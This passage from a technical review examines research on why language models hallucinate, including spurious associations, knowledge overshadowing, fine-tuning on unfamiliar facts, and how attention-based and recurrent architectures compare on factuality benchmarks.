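Stated confidence and self-consistency both rose with overlap. Wang and colleagues conclude that strong associations make models more confident even when they are wrong. However, they don't report excluding correct answers from these averages. For example, Paris and France share many articles, and "Paris" is the right answer to a question about France's capital. If answers with high overlap are more often right, average confidence should rise with overlap even in a model that is never misled by associations.

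The results for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B are stronger evidence. The AUROC of all five detectors fell as overlap rose, and in the group with the highest overlap most of them were barely better than chance. A change in the share of correct answers wouldn't cause this by itself, because AUROC doesn't depend on how many answers are right or wrong. But overlap may be correlated with something else that makes errors hard to detect, such as the kind of question. SimpleQA errors also include mistakes that a model copied from web pages, and it might repeat those mistakes with confidence for other reasons.

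A more direct test would use only questions the model got wrong, and compare each question's overlap with the model's answer to its overlap with the correct one, as in the Adve example. If the wrong answer usually had more overlap, and more so when the model was confident, the result would be harder to explain without spurious associations.

### A theorem about simpler learners

Wang and colleagues also proved a result about kernel regression, a method that predicts a label for a new case from the labels of similar cases. A function k(x, x′), called the kernel, measures how similar two cases are. Given N training cases x₁, x₂ and so on, with labels y₁, y₂ and so on, the method finds the function f that minimises

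(1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖².

The sum measures how badly f fits the training labels. The term ‖f‖² is larger for more irregular functions, and λ sets how heavily the method penalizes them.

The labels are +1 and −1, which could stand for Russia and Bulgaria. Most of the possible cases are of two kinds:

- In the correlated region, the case nearly determines the label. In one half of the region 99% of the labels are +1, and in the other half 99% are −1.
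- In the noisy region, each label is a coin toss, so a learner can only memorize it.

In this model, ρ is roughly the share of cases in the correlated region. It no longer measures the strength of the link, which stays at 99%.

The average label is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 in one half of the correlated region, −0.98 in the other, and 0 in the noisy region. The size of the output, |f(x)|, serves as the learner's confidence. A detector flags any output whose size is below a threshold τ. It is meant to accept training cases and flag guesses about new ones.

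The table gives |f(x)| for three learners when there is a large amount of training data.

| Learner | Correlated region: seen / new | Noisy region: seen / new |
|---|---|---|
| Penalized (λ above 0, ordinary kernel) | about 0.98 / about 0.98 | about 0 / about 0 |
| Pure memorizer (very narrow kernel, tiny or zero λ) | near 1 / 0 | near 1 / 0 |
| Memorizes and generalizes (λ = 0, suitable kernel) | 1 / about 0.98 | 1 / about 0 |

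The penalized learner picks up the correlation and smooths away everything else. With τ = 0.5, a detector would accept all the learner's guesses in the correlated region and flag even the facts the learner was trained on in the noisy region.

The pure memorizer treats two cases as similar only if they are almost identical. It outputs 0 for any new case, so the detector works perfectly. But it can't predict anything it hasn't seen, even where a simple rule would be right 99% of the time.

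The third learner is the most like a language model, because it stores individual facts and also learns general patterns. It fits even the random labels exactly and loses hardly any accuracy on new cases, which researchers call benign overfitting. One way to achieve this is to add a narrow spike to a broad kernel. The spike stores each training case, and the broad part captures the general pattern. The detector now works in the noisy region, where the output is 1 for training cases and about 0 for new ones. But in the correlated region it accepts new cases, because their output of about 0.98 is far above τ.

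This supports the claim Huang, Zhu and colleagues made about Raul and Java, that useful generalization and confident invention come from the same source. But the 0.98 is also a correct estimate, because it corresponds to a probability of 0.99 for the more likely label, which is right 99% of the time. The learner is calibrated, yet the theorem counts its guess as a failure of detection because the guess comes from a pattern rather than a record of the case.

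The proof covers only thresholds below 0.98, so the theorem doesn't show that every possible threshold fails, although the paper's wording in places suggests that it does. For the third learner, a threshold of 0.99 would accept the training cases, whose outputs are exactly 1, and flag nearly all new ones once there was enough data. This follows from the same error bound that the proof uses. The remaining gap of 0.02 is small, like the one between 0.901 and near certainty in the surname example, and would help only someone who could measure a model's confidence very precisely.

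Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to transformers by using the fact that, under idealized conditions, an extremely wide neural network behaves like kernel regression with λ = 0. Real language models, however, have finite width, and their training minimises a different loss. The researchers also trained a small fully connected network, updating all its layers in one case and only the last in the other. In both cases, a confidence-based detector got steadily worse as the correlated region grew, so the prediction holds somewhat beyond the conditions of the proof.

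### Replications and remedies

The 2026 programme of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper by Wang and colleagues, but no independent group seems to have published a replication as of early October 2026. The nearest study is *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026). It tests models on about 200 invented subjects for each of several relations, such as a star and its constellation, and compares how often they invent an answer with how often they refuse. It links invention to how closely a relation follows a simple linear rule inside the model. To avoid giving invented people demographic traits, the researchers left out the relation between people and their native languages. That relation is the one most like the link between surnames and birthplaces, so the study doesn't test Wang and colleagues' main claim.

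Many papers study how to stop models from learning spurious associations. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, 2026) surveys this work for machine learning in general. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a way to find such associations without knowing them in advance, and reports better results than earlier methods on real fine-tuning tasks. In the surname experiments, however, the models learn the link during pretraining.

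*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a remedy called causal reward modelling, for the stage where developers train a model with rewards. If two prompts x and x′ differ only in a spurious feature, the same answer y must get the same reward:

r(x, y) = r(x′, y).

One version averages the reward for an answer over all values of the spurious feature. This suits features that are irrelevant to the question, such as a polite tone. Surnames are harder to handle because they help identify the person. Changing "Howell" in "Where was Gracie Tessa Howell born?" makes the question about someone else, so the right answer should change too. Averaging over surnames would discourage the model from guessing based on them, but it would also stop rewarding the model for recalling facts about the right person.

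*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) looks for a better way to detect errors that a model repeats with confidence, which it calls "stubborn hallucinations". It argues that probes miss these errors, as semantic entropy does, because they examine the network without disturbing it. It proposes measuring gradient sensitivity instead, which is how sharply the model's behaviour responds to a small disturbance. This is plausible for the surname case if a remembered birthplace is more stable than a guessed one. Even then, it could only separate memories from guesses, so it couldn't pick out the 198 wrong guesses. Rewording the question probably wouldn't either, because the surname stays the same in every version.

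*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) distinguishes errors where the model has no preferred answer from errors where it concentrates on a wrong association. It predicts that uncertainty will be a weak signal for the second kind and recommends checking against external evidence. When a model guesses from a surname, it lacks the fact but still strongly prefers one answer, so the error has features of both kinds. The recommendation still suits these guesses, because in the invented population a list of the 10,000 known names would identify every unseen person, whatever the value of ρ. Such a list would be harder to make for real people, since many share a name and most developers don't publish their training data.

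## Experiments on uneven and unfamiliar training examples

In the planted-surname experiment, the models guessed about people who did not appear in their training data. Models also get questions wrong when the answer was in their training data, partly because some facts appear far more often than others.

### Common facts and rare ones

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where a question contains several conditions and the model follows the one that dominates its training data while neglecting another. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. Text about famous North Koreans is mostly about politicians, so "North Korea" outweighed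 "singer".

For the 2025 paper, the researchers trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, which let them control how often each fact appeared. The facts came in pairs that shared most of their wording and differed in a short cue. An everyday equivalent is "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day", where "New" and "Groundhog" are the cues. They included more examples of one fact in each pair than of the other and checked how often the model gave the common answer to the rare cue, as in "Happy Groundhog Year".

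They divide the share of rare-cue prompts that get the common answer by the share of common-cue prompts that get it. The result, R, is 0 if the model never makes the mistake and 1 if the cue makes no difference to its answer. They varied three things, one at a time:

- P, the number of common examples for each rare one, from 2 to 100.
- L, the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the cue, from 1 to 100.
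- S, the size of the model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each:

R = α log(P/P₀), R = β log(L/L₀), R = γ log(S/S₀),

where the Greek letters and the values with a subscript are constants fitted to the results.

The prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven tokens, one of which is the cue "singer", so L is 7. Suppose R is 20% when P is 10 and 40% when P is 100. Each tenfold increase in P then adds 20 percentage points to R. Quadrupling the number of texts about North Korean singers would lower P from 100 to 25 and R from 40% to 28%. Adding rare examples therefore reduces R, but slowly. The law describes only the tested range, because R can't exceed 100% and the line can't continue forever.

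Surprisingly, larger models did worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their data more efficiently and so merge rare facts into common ones. But they can also store more rare facts from ordinary text, and a dataset of random tokens may not reflect that advantage.

The researchers then used the fitted lines to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on artificial facts, written in ordinary language, about things such as places, times and logical order. The predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate on average, so a true rate of 50% might be predicted as 46% or 54%. This is better evidence than the original fit, but the new tasks had the same paired structure, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet measure P precisely in real text.

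In one of its examples from a commercial-scale model, DeepSeek-V3 attributed a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures" to Kaplan, an author of a more famous paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay. This error resembles a fabricated reference, but one case isn't enough to tell how many false references arise this way.

If a model has learned the rare fact but doesn't output it, changing how the program picks tokens might recover it. Zhang and colleagues remove a word from the question and score each possible answer by the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with the word and its probability without it. When they asked about a famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model answered "Yoshua Bengio". If Bengio's probability were 0.5 with the word "African" and 0.6 without it, he would score −0.18. Another researcher with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.005 would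 score 2.30, so the method would choose that researcher instead.

On a synthetic test set, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5%. Picking the most consistent of several answers instead lowered accuracy slightly, from 21.6% to 20.8%, as expected if the model repeats the common answer. The recovered answers show that the model often had usable information about the rare fact.

### Two scientists and a car wash

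Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a similar competition in more general terms. In their account, a prompt z activates pairs consisting of a "key" k, such as a salient word, and a "task" t, such as a relation to look up. The probability of an answer y is a weighted sum over these pairs:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) P(y | z; k, t).

One example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because walking is the usual choice for short distances, but the car has to be there to be washed.

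They prove that the shortcut answer will win if its pair was common enough in pretraining. If the shortcut pair appeared 900 times and the correct pair 100 times, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the shortcut. However, the proof assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change these odds, which is close to assuming the conclusion. If the prompt were 20 times as likely under the correct pair, the odds would become 9 to 20 and the correct answer would win. Hu and colleagues extend the result to such cases, where the shortcut wins only if its advantage from pretraining outweighs the prompt's evidence for the correct answer.

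The researchers built a benchmark, TrapQA, with two sets of questions. Each of the 2,925 questions in Scientist QA names two scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles, gives a description that broadly fits both, and adds a fact that rules out one. The model must pick the other. In separate "probe" questions, the researchers also ask about the deciding fact for each scientist. The models had no search tools. In the table, "low" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the model may do before it answers.

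| Model | Wrong with names only | Wrong with profiles supplied | Wrong when both probes were right | Share of errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 78% |
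| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 3.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 0% | 6.3% | 53% |

The models made many errors on questions even when they could state both relevant facts separately. They almost never made mistakes when given the profiles, so the difficulty was in recalling the right fact when needed, not in comparing two descriptions. Gemini's low error rates are hard to compare with those of the other models because Gemini helped write the questions.

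Hu and colleagues report that the models got both probes wrong in at most 5.5% of their errors. This figure excludes errors where exactly one probe was wrong, which make up 59% of its errors for Claude on the high setting. A model that lacks one of the two facts may have no way to choose, so missing knowledge probably matters more than the 5.5% suggests.

All eight settings made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Claude on the low setting was wrong 17.4% of the time in those cases and 34.2% of the time otherwise. This also doesn't fit a simple version of the frequency theory, which predicts more errors in those cases because models prefer whatever they have seen most. A model has presumably read more about famous people, which makes it easier to rule them out. The researchers conclude that the shortcut must be a link between a scientist and a particular attribute,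 such as an award or an institution, but they couldn't measure how often such links occurred in the training data of these commercial models.

The other set, Real-Life Constrained QA, has 500 questions about everyday choices, like the car wash example, where the prompt itself contains the information needed to decide. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk there without it. Gemini chose wrongly on 3.6% of the questions, GPT on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek Chat on 36.4%.

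Neither set measures fabrication directly, because the model picks from two given options, and the researchers say their tests do not cover open-ended invention from missing knowledge. Scientist QA does show that displaced facts are hard to detect. On a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53, and the best detector based on internal activations reached 0.66. A program that checked each answer against both full profiles reached 0.99, but it had evidence the other detectors lacked.

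### Sentence patterns as cues

The competing cue can also be grammatical. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements about pairs such as a place and its country. Each kind of relation had its own sequence of parts of speech, and the wording gave as little information as possible about the relation. For example, one pattern produced sentences in which X "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" Y.

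The instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the pairs correctly with the pattern from training, and 40% with a pattern that belonged to another relation. It still got 93% right when near-opposites replaced the words but the grammar stayed the same.

Some of the wrong answers fit the borrowed pattern. Given the United Kingdom in the pattern for countries, the 7-billion-parameter model answered "England" instead of the expected London. Given Catalonia in the pattern for what kind of thing something is, it answered "province" instead of Spain. The nonsense prompt "Ontario becomes existential pancakes during" produced "the Ottawa River" instead of Toronto.

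Shaib and colleagues describe their evidence on hallucination as preliminary, and it can be interpreted differently. Their neutral sentences don't specify a relation, so the models had only the grammatical pattern to indicate which one was meant. "England" is a reasonable association with the United Kingdom. The experiment shows that a model can learn to rely on sentence structure, but these answers are mostly completions of unclear prompts rather than false statements about the world.

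### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Developers fine-tune a model on answers written by people or other models, and some of these answers contain facts the model hasn't learned. Several researchers had suspected that training on such answers teaches the model to state things without any basis. The usual evidence for this is *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024).

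They worked with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and factual questions such as who founded a given organization. To find out which facts the model already had, they gave it each question in ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt they took its most probable answer and 16 random samples, 170 answers in all. They sorted the questions into four groups:

- Highly known (24%): the most probable answer was always right.
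- Maybe known (23%): the most probable answer was right for some prompts.
- Weakly known (17%): the most probable answer was never right, but some random samples were.
- Unknown (36%): the model never gave the right answer.

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on the test peaked after five to ten passes through the examples, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. After that, accuracy fell as the model learned the rest. A simple formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

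accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned),

where accuracy is a percentage and both quantities are fractions of the whole fine-tuning set. Suppose half of the set is unknown. If the model has learned all the known half and a tenth of the unknown half, the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.42 = 40.1. Once it has learned everything, the formula gives 36.4. In the actual experiment with this mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

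Fine-tuning on unknown facts made the model worse even on facts it had reliably known. When the researchers fine-tuned it only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. With only highly known facts, it stayed above 98%. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of relation absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, learning where an unfamiliar place is could affect answers about who founded a company.

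Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. They used accuracy as a proxy for hallucination, which is fair here because the model answered every question, so each wrong answer was a false statement. But accuracy would also fall if storing new facts had overwritten old ones. They tested only one model. A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), points out that the earlier studies mixed different types of knowledge in training.

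They also tried replacing the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got 36% of all the questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% and 57% under ordinary fine-tuning. The new labels removed more than half of the wrong answers, but also about one in six of the right ones. Long training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

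### The best blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why relabelling a few thousand examples might change answers about subjects that aren't among them. When an example concerns something unfamiliar, a model struggles to link the question to its answer. It can still reduce its loss by learning what sort of reply such questions usually get, which Kang and colleagues call a "blind guess". They hypothesise that the model later gives the same guess in response to other unfamiliar questions.

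They tested this with Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. For these questions, a model that gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each has an average loss of 0.69 (−ln 0.5), while one that spreads its probability evenly over all four letters has a loss of 1.39. As new questions became less familiar, the model trained on the second set moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was, while the model trained on the first set moved towards an even split over all four letters.

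An experiment on open trivia questions compared three ways of labelling the fine-tuning data. A model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A model trained with "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions said "I don't know" more often instead. A control used the same number of "I don't know" labels but placed them at random, and the model's tendency to abstain no longer depended on how familiar the question was. Since both sets had the same number of these labels, the effect came from placing them on questions the model couldn't answer.

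Training with rewards had a similar effect. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing could never score worse than abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0, guessing scored better on average only if the answer had more than a 60% chance of being right (2p − 3(1 − p) > 0), and the model abstained on unfamiliar questions. The first scheme creates the same incentive to guess during training that Kalai and colleagues find in benchmarks.

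Kang and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues are often cited together, but they measured different things. Kang's experiments changed what a model says about subjects it doesn't know, without needing it to memorize new facts. In Gekhman's experiments, the most striking drops in accuracy were on facts the model already knew, and they appeared only after it had memorized the new ones. A learned blind guess explains Kang's result well, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model would stop correctly answering questions it used to get right every time.

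### When invention begins

Both studies started from a pretrained model. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) instead followed a small model, with 44 million parameters, from the start of its training. The model trained on invented biographies in which each person had a unique name and six randomly assigned attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers tested it on new wordings, so it couldn't succeed by repeating memorized sentences.

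The model learned in three phases. First, it quickly learned how common each attribute value was in the whole population. Its performance then plateaued for a long time at the level of an ideal learner that knows these frequencies but nothing about individuals. With 100 equally common birthplaces, the loss at this level is ln 100, or about 4.6. Finally, the model began to link individuals to their attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and the plateau was shorter when a few people appeared much more often than the rest.

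According to Zucchet and colleagues, the model started giving specific, overconfident answers about people who weren't in the data as soon as it began to learn about individuals. During the plateau before that, it in effect spread its probability evenly over all 100 cities for everybody, which is the right response for unfamiliar people. If it instead gave a random city a probability of 0.9 and divided the rest equally among the others, its average loss on unfamiliar people would be 6.8, worse than the 4.6 during the plateau.

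The planted surname link can't be the cause here, because the attributes were random. The model had learned to turn a name into a definite answer, and it did so for any name. This doesn't contradict the calibration assumption behind the singleton theorem. That assumption concerns text like the training data, where these unfamiliar people never appear.

The same researchers found that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly corrupted what the model had stored about the old ones. This supports the overwriting explanation of Gekhman's result. However, their model had 44 million parameters and may overwrite facts more easily than a commercial model.

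### How gradient descent fills the gap

Training also affects which unseen statements a network treats as true. For an attention layer with two weight matrices, Huang and colleagues explain why a model would infer from where Raul lives that he speaks French or codes in Java.

An attention layer uses a value matrix W_V to extract information from earlier tokens and an output matrix W_O to turn it into a prediction. Only their product, W = W_O W_Vᵀ, affects the output, so a single combined matrix could make the same predictions. But when the matrices are trained separately, gradient descent favours solutions in which the product has a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). Matrices with a small nuclear norm tend to have a simple structure, with rows built from a few basic patterns. Training a single combined matrix usually leads to a small Frobenius norm instead (the square root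 of the sum of its squared entries).

A two-by-two table shows the difference, although it simplifies the actual problem. The rows are Alice and Raul, and the columns are "lives in Paris" and "speaks French". Training supplies three of the entries, all equal to 1, and leaves open whether Raul speaks French:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest at x = 0, so the learner with a combined matrix leaves the gap empty. The nuclear norm of this table is √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|), which falls from 2.24 at x = 0 to its minimum of 2 at x = 1. The learner with separate matrices therefore infers that Raul speaks French, because this makes his row the same as Alice's.

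The calculation doesn't depend on what the columns mean. If the second column were "codes in Java", x would still be 1. Huang and colleagues show that whether the layer fills the gap depends only on the proportion of people whose fact and consequence both appear in the data. In their experiments with large models, as few as four such people for each pair were enough.

The theory covers a single simplified layer, so it suggests a cause for the large models' behaviour but does not prove it. The researchers also connect the theory to hallucination after fine-tuning on new facts. It fits cases where a model applies a new fact too broadly, but not the loss of old facts in Gekhman's experiment, where nothing paired the old answers with new ones.

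### Displaced, missing or overwritten

In nearly all of these experiments, the model fell back on something that had reduced its loss in training, such as a common association, a pattern shared with other people or the usual reply to unfamiliar questions. None of the experiments needed false statements in the training data to produce false answers. They differ in whether the model knew the right fact. In overshadowing and many TrapQA errors, it knows the fact but uses something else. With Raul's programming language and Zucchet's strangers, it lacks the fact and fills the gap. In Kang's results, a learned habit of answering determines whether the model fills the gap at all.

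These explanations imply different remedies. Drawing a model's attention to the condition it neglected should recover a displaced fact, but won't help if the model lacks the fact. Changing the replies in fine-tuning examples should change how often a model answers questions about people it doesn't know, even if its stored facts stay the same. This may work less well where a strong pattern suggests an answer, as happened with refusal training in the planted-surname experiment.

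The hardest case to classify is a fact that a model could state before fine-tuning and gets wrong afterwards. Gekhman's "I don't know" labels don't identify the cause, because they both removed the habit of answering unfamiliar questions and left the model with no new facts to store. Either change could explain the improvement.

A better test would fine-tune a model on new facts until it lost some old ones, then retrain it briefly on other old facts that it had never lost. If the lost answers came back, the model must still have had them, and fine-tuning had changed only whether it used them. If they stayed lost, fine-tuning had probably overwritten them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* cites work by Sun and colleagues, who found that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. If the model's wrong answers came mostly from its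 new examples, that would suggest those answers had displaced the lost facts. A wide range of plausible answers of the right type would suggest that the model was guessing.

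## Comparing attention-based and recurrent architectures

Nearly all the language models in the experiments so far were transformers, so the results can't show whether the transformer design itself encourages fabrication. Recurrent models, the main alternative, are trained on the same objective and also produce text one token at a time, but they use the preceding text differently.

### Looking back and carrying a summary

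An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. To process a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the similarities into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. Suppose a text says that Ana lives in Lima and Ben in Oslo, and ends with "Ana's city is". A layer that gives "Lima" a weight of 0.95 passes on mostly information about Lima, however far back that word appeared.

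A recurrent model instead carries a state, a fixed set of numbers that it updates with each token. Mamba, a well-known recurrent family, uses a rule of this form:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, yₜ = C hₜ,

where xₜ represents the current token, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the layer's output. Suppose the state is a single number, with A = 0.5 and B = 1. The inputs 4, 0 and 2 produce the states 4, 2 and 3, while the inputs 0, 2 and 2 produce 0, 2 and 3. Both sequences end in the same state, so the model can no longer distinguish them. Real states are far larger, and Mamba varies B and C with the input to filter what it keeps, but the state doesn't grow with the text.

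In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a standard attention layer stores 512 megabytes for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while the recurrent layer in their model stores about one megabyte.

Attention should therefore be better at copying and at looking up details in a long text. Recurrence should be better suited to tracking something that keeps changing, such as the position of a ball under moving cups. We can't infer much about fabrication from either expectation, because when someone asks where an obscure novelist was born, the answer isn't in the earlier text and has to come from the model's weights.

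### Twenty tasks and no overall winner

*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2025) compared attention-based models, recurrent models and hybrids, which contain both kinds of layer. The models ranged from under 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The paper tested them on 20 tasks in six groups: answering questions from memory, summarization, reading comprehension, following instructions, detecting hallucinations and checking facts.

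Neither design consistently did better. The recurrent FalconMamba averaged 41.2 across all tasks, compared with 35.9 for the attention-based Falcon. However, the hybrid Jamba averaged 42.7, compared with 50.4 for Mixtral, an attention-based model of similar size.

The clearest differences were on two tasks, PopQA and MemoTrap. PopQA consists of questions about little-known facts and is scored by exact match, so an answer counts only if it matches the reference. MemoTrap prompts call for a well-known proverb with an altered ending. For example, a prompt might call for a version of "Better late than never" that ends in "early". A model that writes "never" has repeated the memorized proverb instead of following the instruction. Higher scores are better on both tasks.

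| Recurrent or hybrid / attention-based | PopQA | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|
| FalconMamba-7B / Falcon-7B | 0.7 / 17.5 | 58.8 / 38.9 |
| Jamba / Mixtral | 0.4 / 31.9 | 69.3 / 36.1 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B / Gemma2-9B | 16.0 / 21.3 | 42.4 / 34.4 |
| Mamba-2.8B / Pythia-2.8B | 11.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 51.0 |
| Mamba-1.4B / Pythia-1.4B | 8.5 / 4.7 | 47.5 / 56.6 |
| Mamba-790M / Pythia-1B | 7.5 / 2.5 | 50.0 / 54.4 |

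Huang and colleagues conclude from results like those in the first three rows that recurrent and hybrid models miss rare facts but follow the prompt more closely. They compare attention to searching a database made up of the model's parameters. This analogy is doubtful, because an attention layer computes its keys and values from the tokens in the prompt. The analogy fits looking up Ana's city in a text better than recalling a fact from training.

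The last three rows show the opposite pattern and are the fairer comparison. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem note in *From Architecture to Output* (2026) that the Pythia and Mamba models were trained on the same collection of text and use the same tokenizer. Falcon and FalconMamba, by contrast, have the same developer and size but different training recipes.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the effects need more data to appear, since Pythia and Mamba were trained on 300 billion tokens and the other models on more than a trillion. They may be right, but they support this by stating that Pythia and Mamba improve on MemoTrap as model size increases, which their own results contradict. Pythia's score fell from 72.4 at 160 million parameters to 42.4 at 12 billion, and Mamba's from 71.6 at 130 million to 47.3 at 2.8 billion.

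### What the two scores measure

FalconMamba's PopQA score of 0.7% probably understates its knowledge of uncommon facts. It got 64.1% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where Falcon got 58.7%. Mamba-130M, a recurrent model about 50 times smaller, got 1.9% on PopQA but only 3.6% on TriviaQA, so it is unlikely to know more about obscure subjects than FalconMamba does.

Answer format is a more likely explanation. The TriviaQA prompts included 8 or 64 worked examples, which show a model what a short answer looks like, while the PopQA results list none. Under exact matching, a correct answer inside a long sentence can score zero. PopQA scores can drop sharply even in a model that uses attention. After instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests with good responses), Llama 2 70B fell from 31.9 to 13.0 on PopQA but only from 80.1 to 73.8 on TriviaQA.

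Merrill and colleagues also tested FalconMamba, on different benchmarks. It scored 35.1 on questions that people had typed into a search engine and 67.1 on quiz-show questions. Olmo 3, an attention-based model with about the same number of parameters and training tokens, scored 32.5 and 60.3, so FalconMamba evidently stores plenty of facts.

Even a reliable PopQA score wouldn't measure fabrication, because it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

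MemoTrap has a different weakness, because a model that never learned a proverb can't wrongly complete it from memory. This probably explains why the smallest Pythia and Mamba models scored above 70, higher than every Llama model. A high score may mean that a model follows instructions well or that it has memorized little. FalconMamba's 58.8 is harder to explain this way, given its TriviaQA result, but one pair of models with different training can't establish a general effect of architecture.

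### Size and instruction tuning

Huang and colleagues also averaged the factuality tasks into one score and the faithfulness tasks into another. Factuality generally rose with size in every family, as expected if larger models store more facts. Faithfulness rose with size in attention-based models but hardly changed in recurrent ones. The faithfulness score of Mamba, a recurrent model, was 34.4 at 130 million parameters and 34.5 at 2.8 billion, while that of Pythia, which uses attention, rose from 25.1 at 160 million to 36.9 at 12 billion.

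They interpret this as an inherent ability of recurrent layers to follow the context, but the results on individual tasks are less favourable. The smallest Mamba scored only 1.4 on SQuAD, a reading test, so it was hardly faithful to the text it was given. That score rose to 13.8 as the model grew, but a large fall on MemoTrap pulled the average back down. Most of Pythia's gain came early, since it had already reached 35.4 at 1 billion parameters.

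Instruction tuning raised the faithfulness of most attention-based models, for example by 10.1 points for Llama-3-8B and 13.0 for Gemma2-27B. It lowered the faithfulness of the recurrent and hybrid models by 0.1 to 6.9 points. Factuality rose in some models of each kind and fell in others.

However, these models went through different tuning programmes, and the paired models don't always differ much. Falcon lost 0.7 points of faithfulness and FalconMamba lost 0.3, whereas Gemma2-9B gained 7.6 points and RecurrentGemma-9B lost 0.2.

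### Replacing attention layers in Llama

To control for training data, Huang and colleagues started with a single model, Llama-3-8B, replaced 25% or 50% of its attention layers with Mamba layers, and trained the new layers on ordinary text. Since any newly trained layer might do worse than the original, they also made versions in which they reinitialized and retrained the same share of attention layers. They then instruction-tuned all four versions on the same data.

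The table adds the reported gains from instruction tuning to the earlier scores. The original model was tuned on different data, so only its scores from before tuning are comparable.

| Version | Faithfulness: before → after tuning | Factuality: before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.6 → 47.7 | 48.1 → 49.7 |
| 25% reset | 31.4 → 35.7 | 43.2 → 44.0 |
| 25% replaced with Mamba | 35.7 → 35.9 | 42.9 → 42.5 |
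| 50% reset | 30.3 → 34.8 | 39.0 → 40.6 |
| 50% replaced with Mamba | 34.3 → 34.5 | 39.1 → 39.6 |

Before tuning, the version with 50% Mamba layers was four points more faithful than the version with 50% reset attention layers, but their factuality was practically equal. On questions answered from memory, the Mamba version was even slightly ahead, 33.7 to 31.7. The experiment therefore supports the claim about faithfulness better than the claim about stored facts. The paper reports this control only by task group, so it's unclear whether the PopQA gap remained.

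The advantage in faithfulness disappeared after instruction tuning, and at 50% the reset version ended marginally ahead. Huang and colleagues take the small gain in the Mamba versions as a sign that these layers already follow the context. But the reset layers may have been further from recovery, so that any extra training helped them more. The researchers don't describe how they initialized the Mamba layers, and a better starting point would have given these layers a head start unrelated to recurrence.

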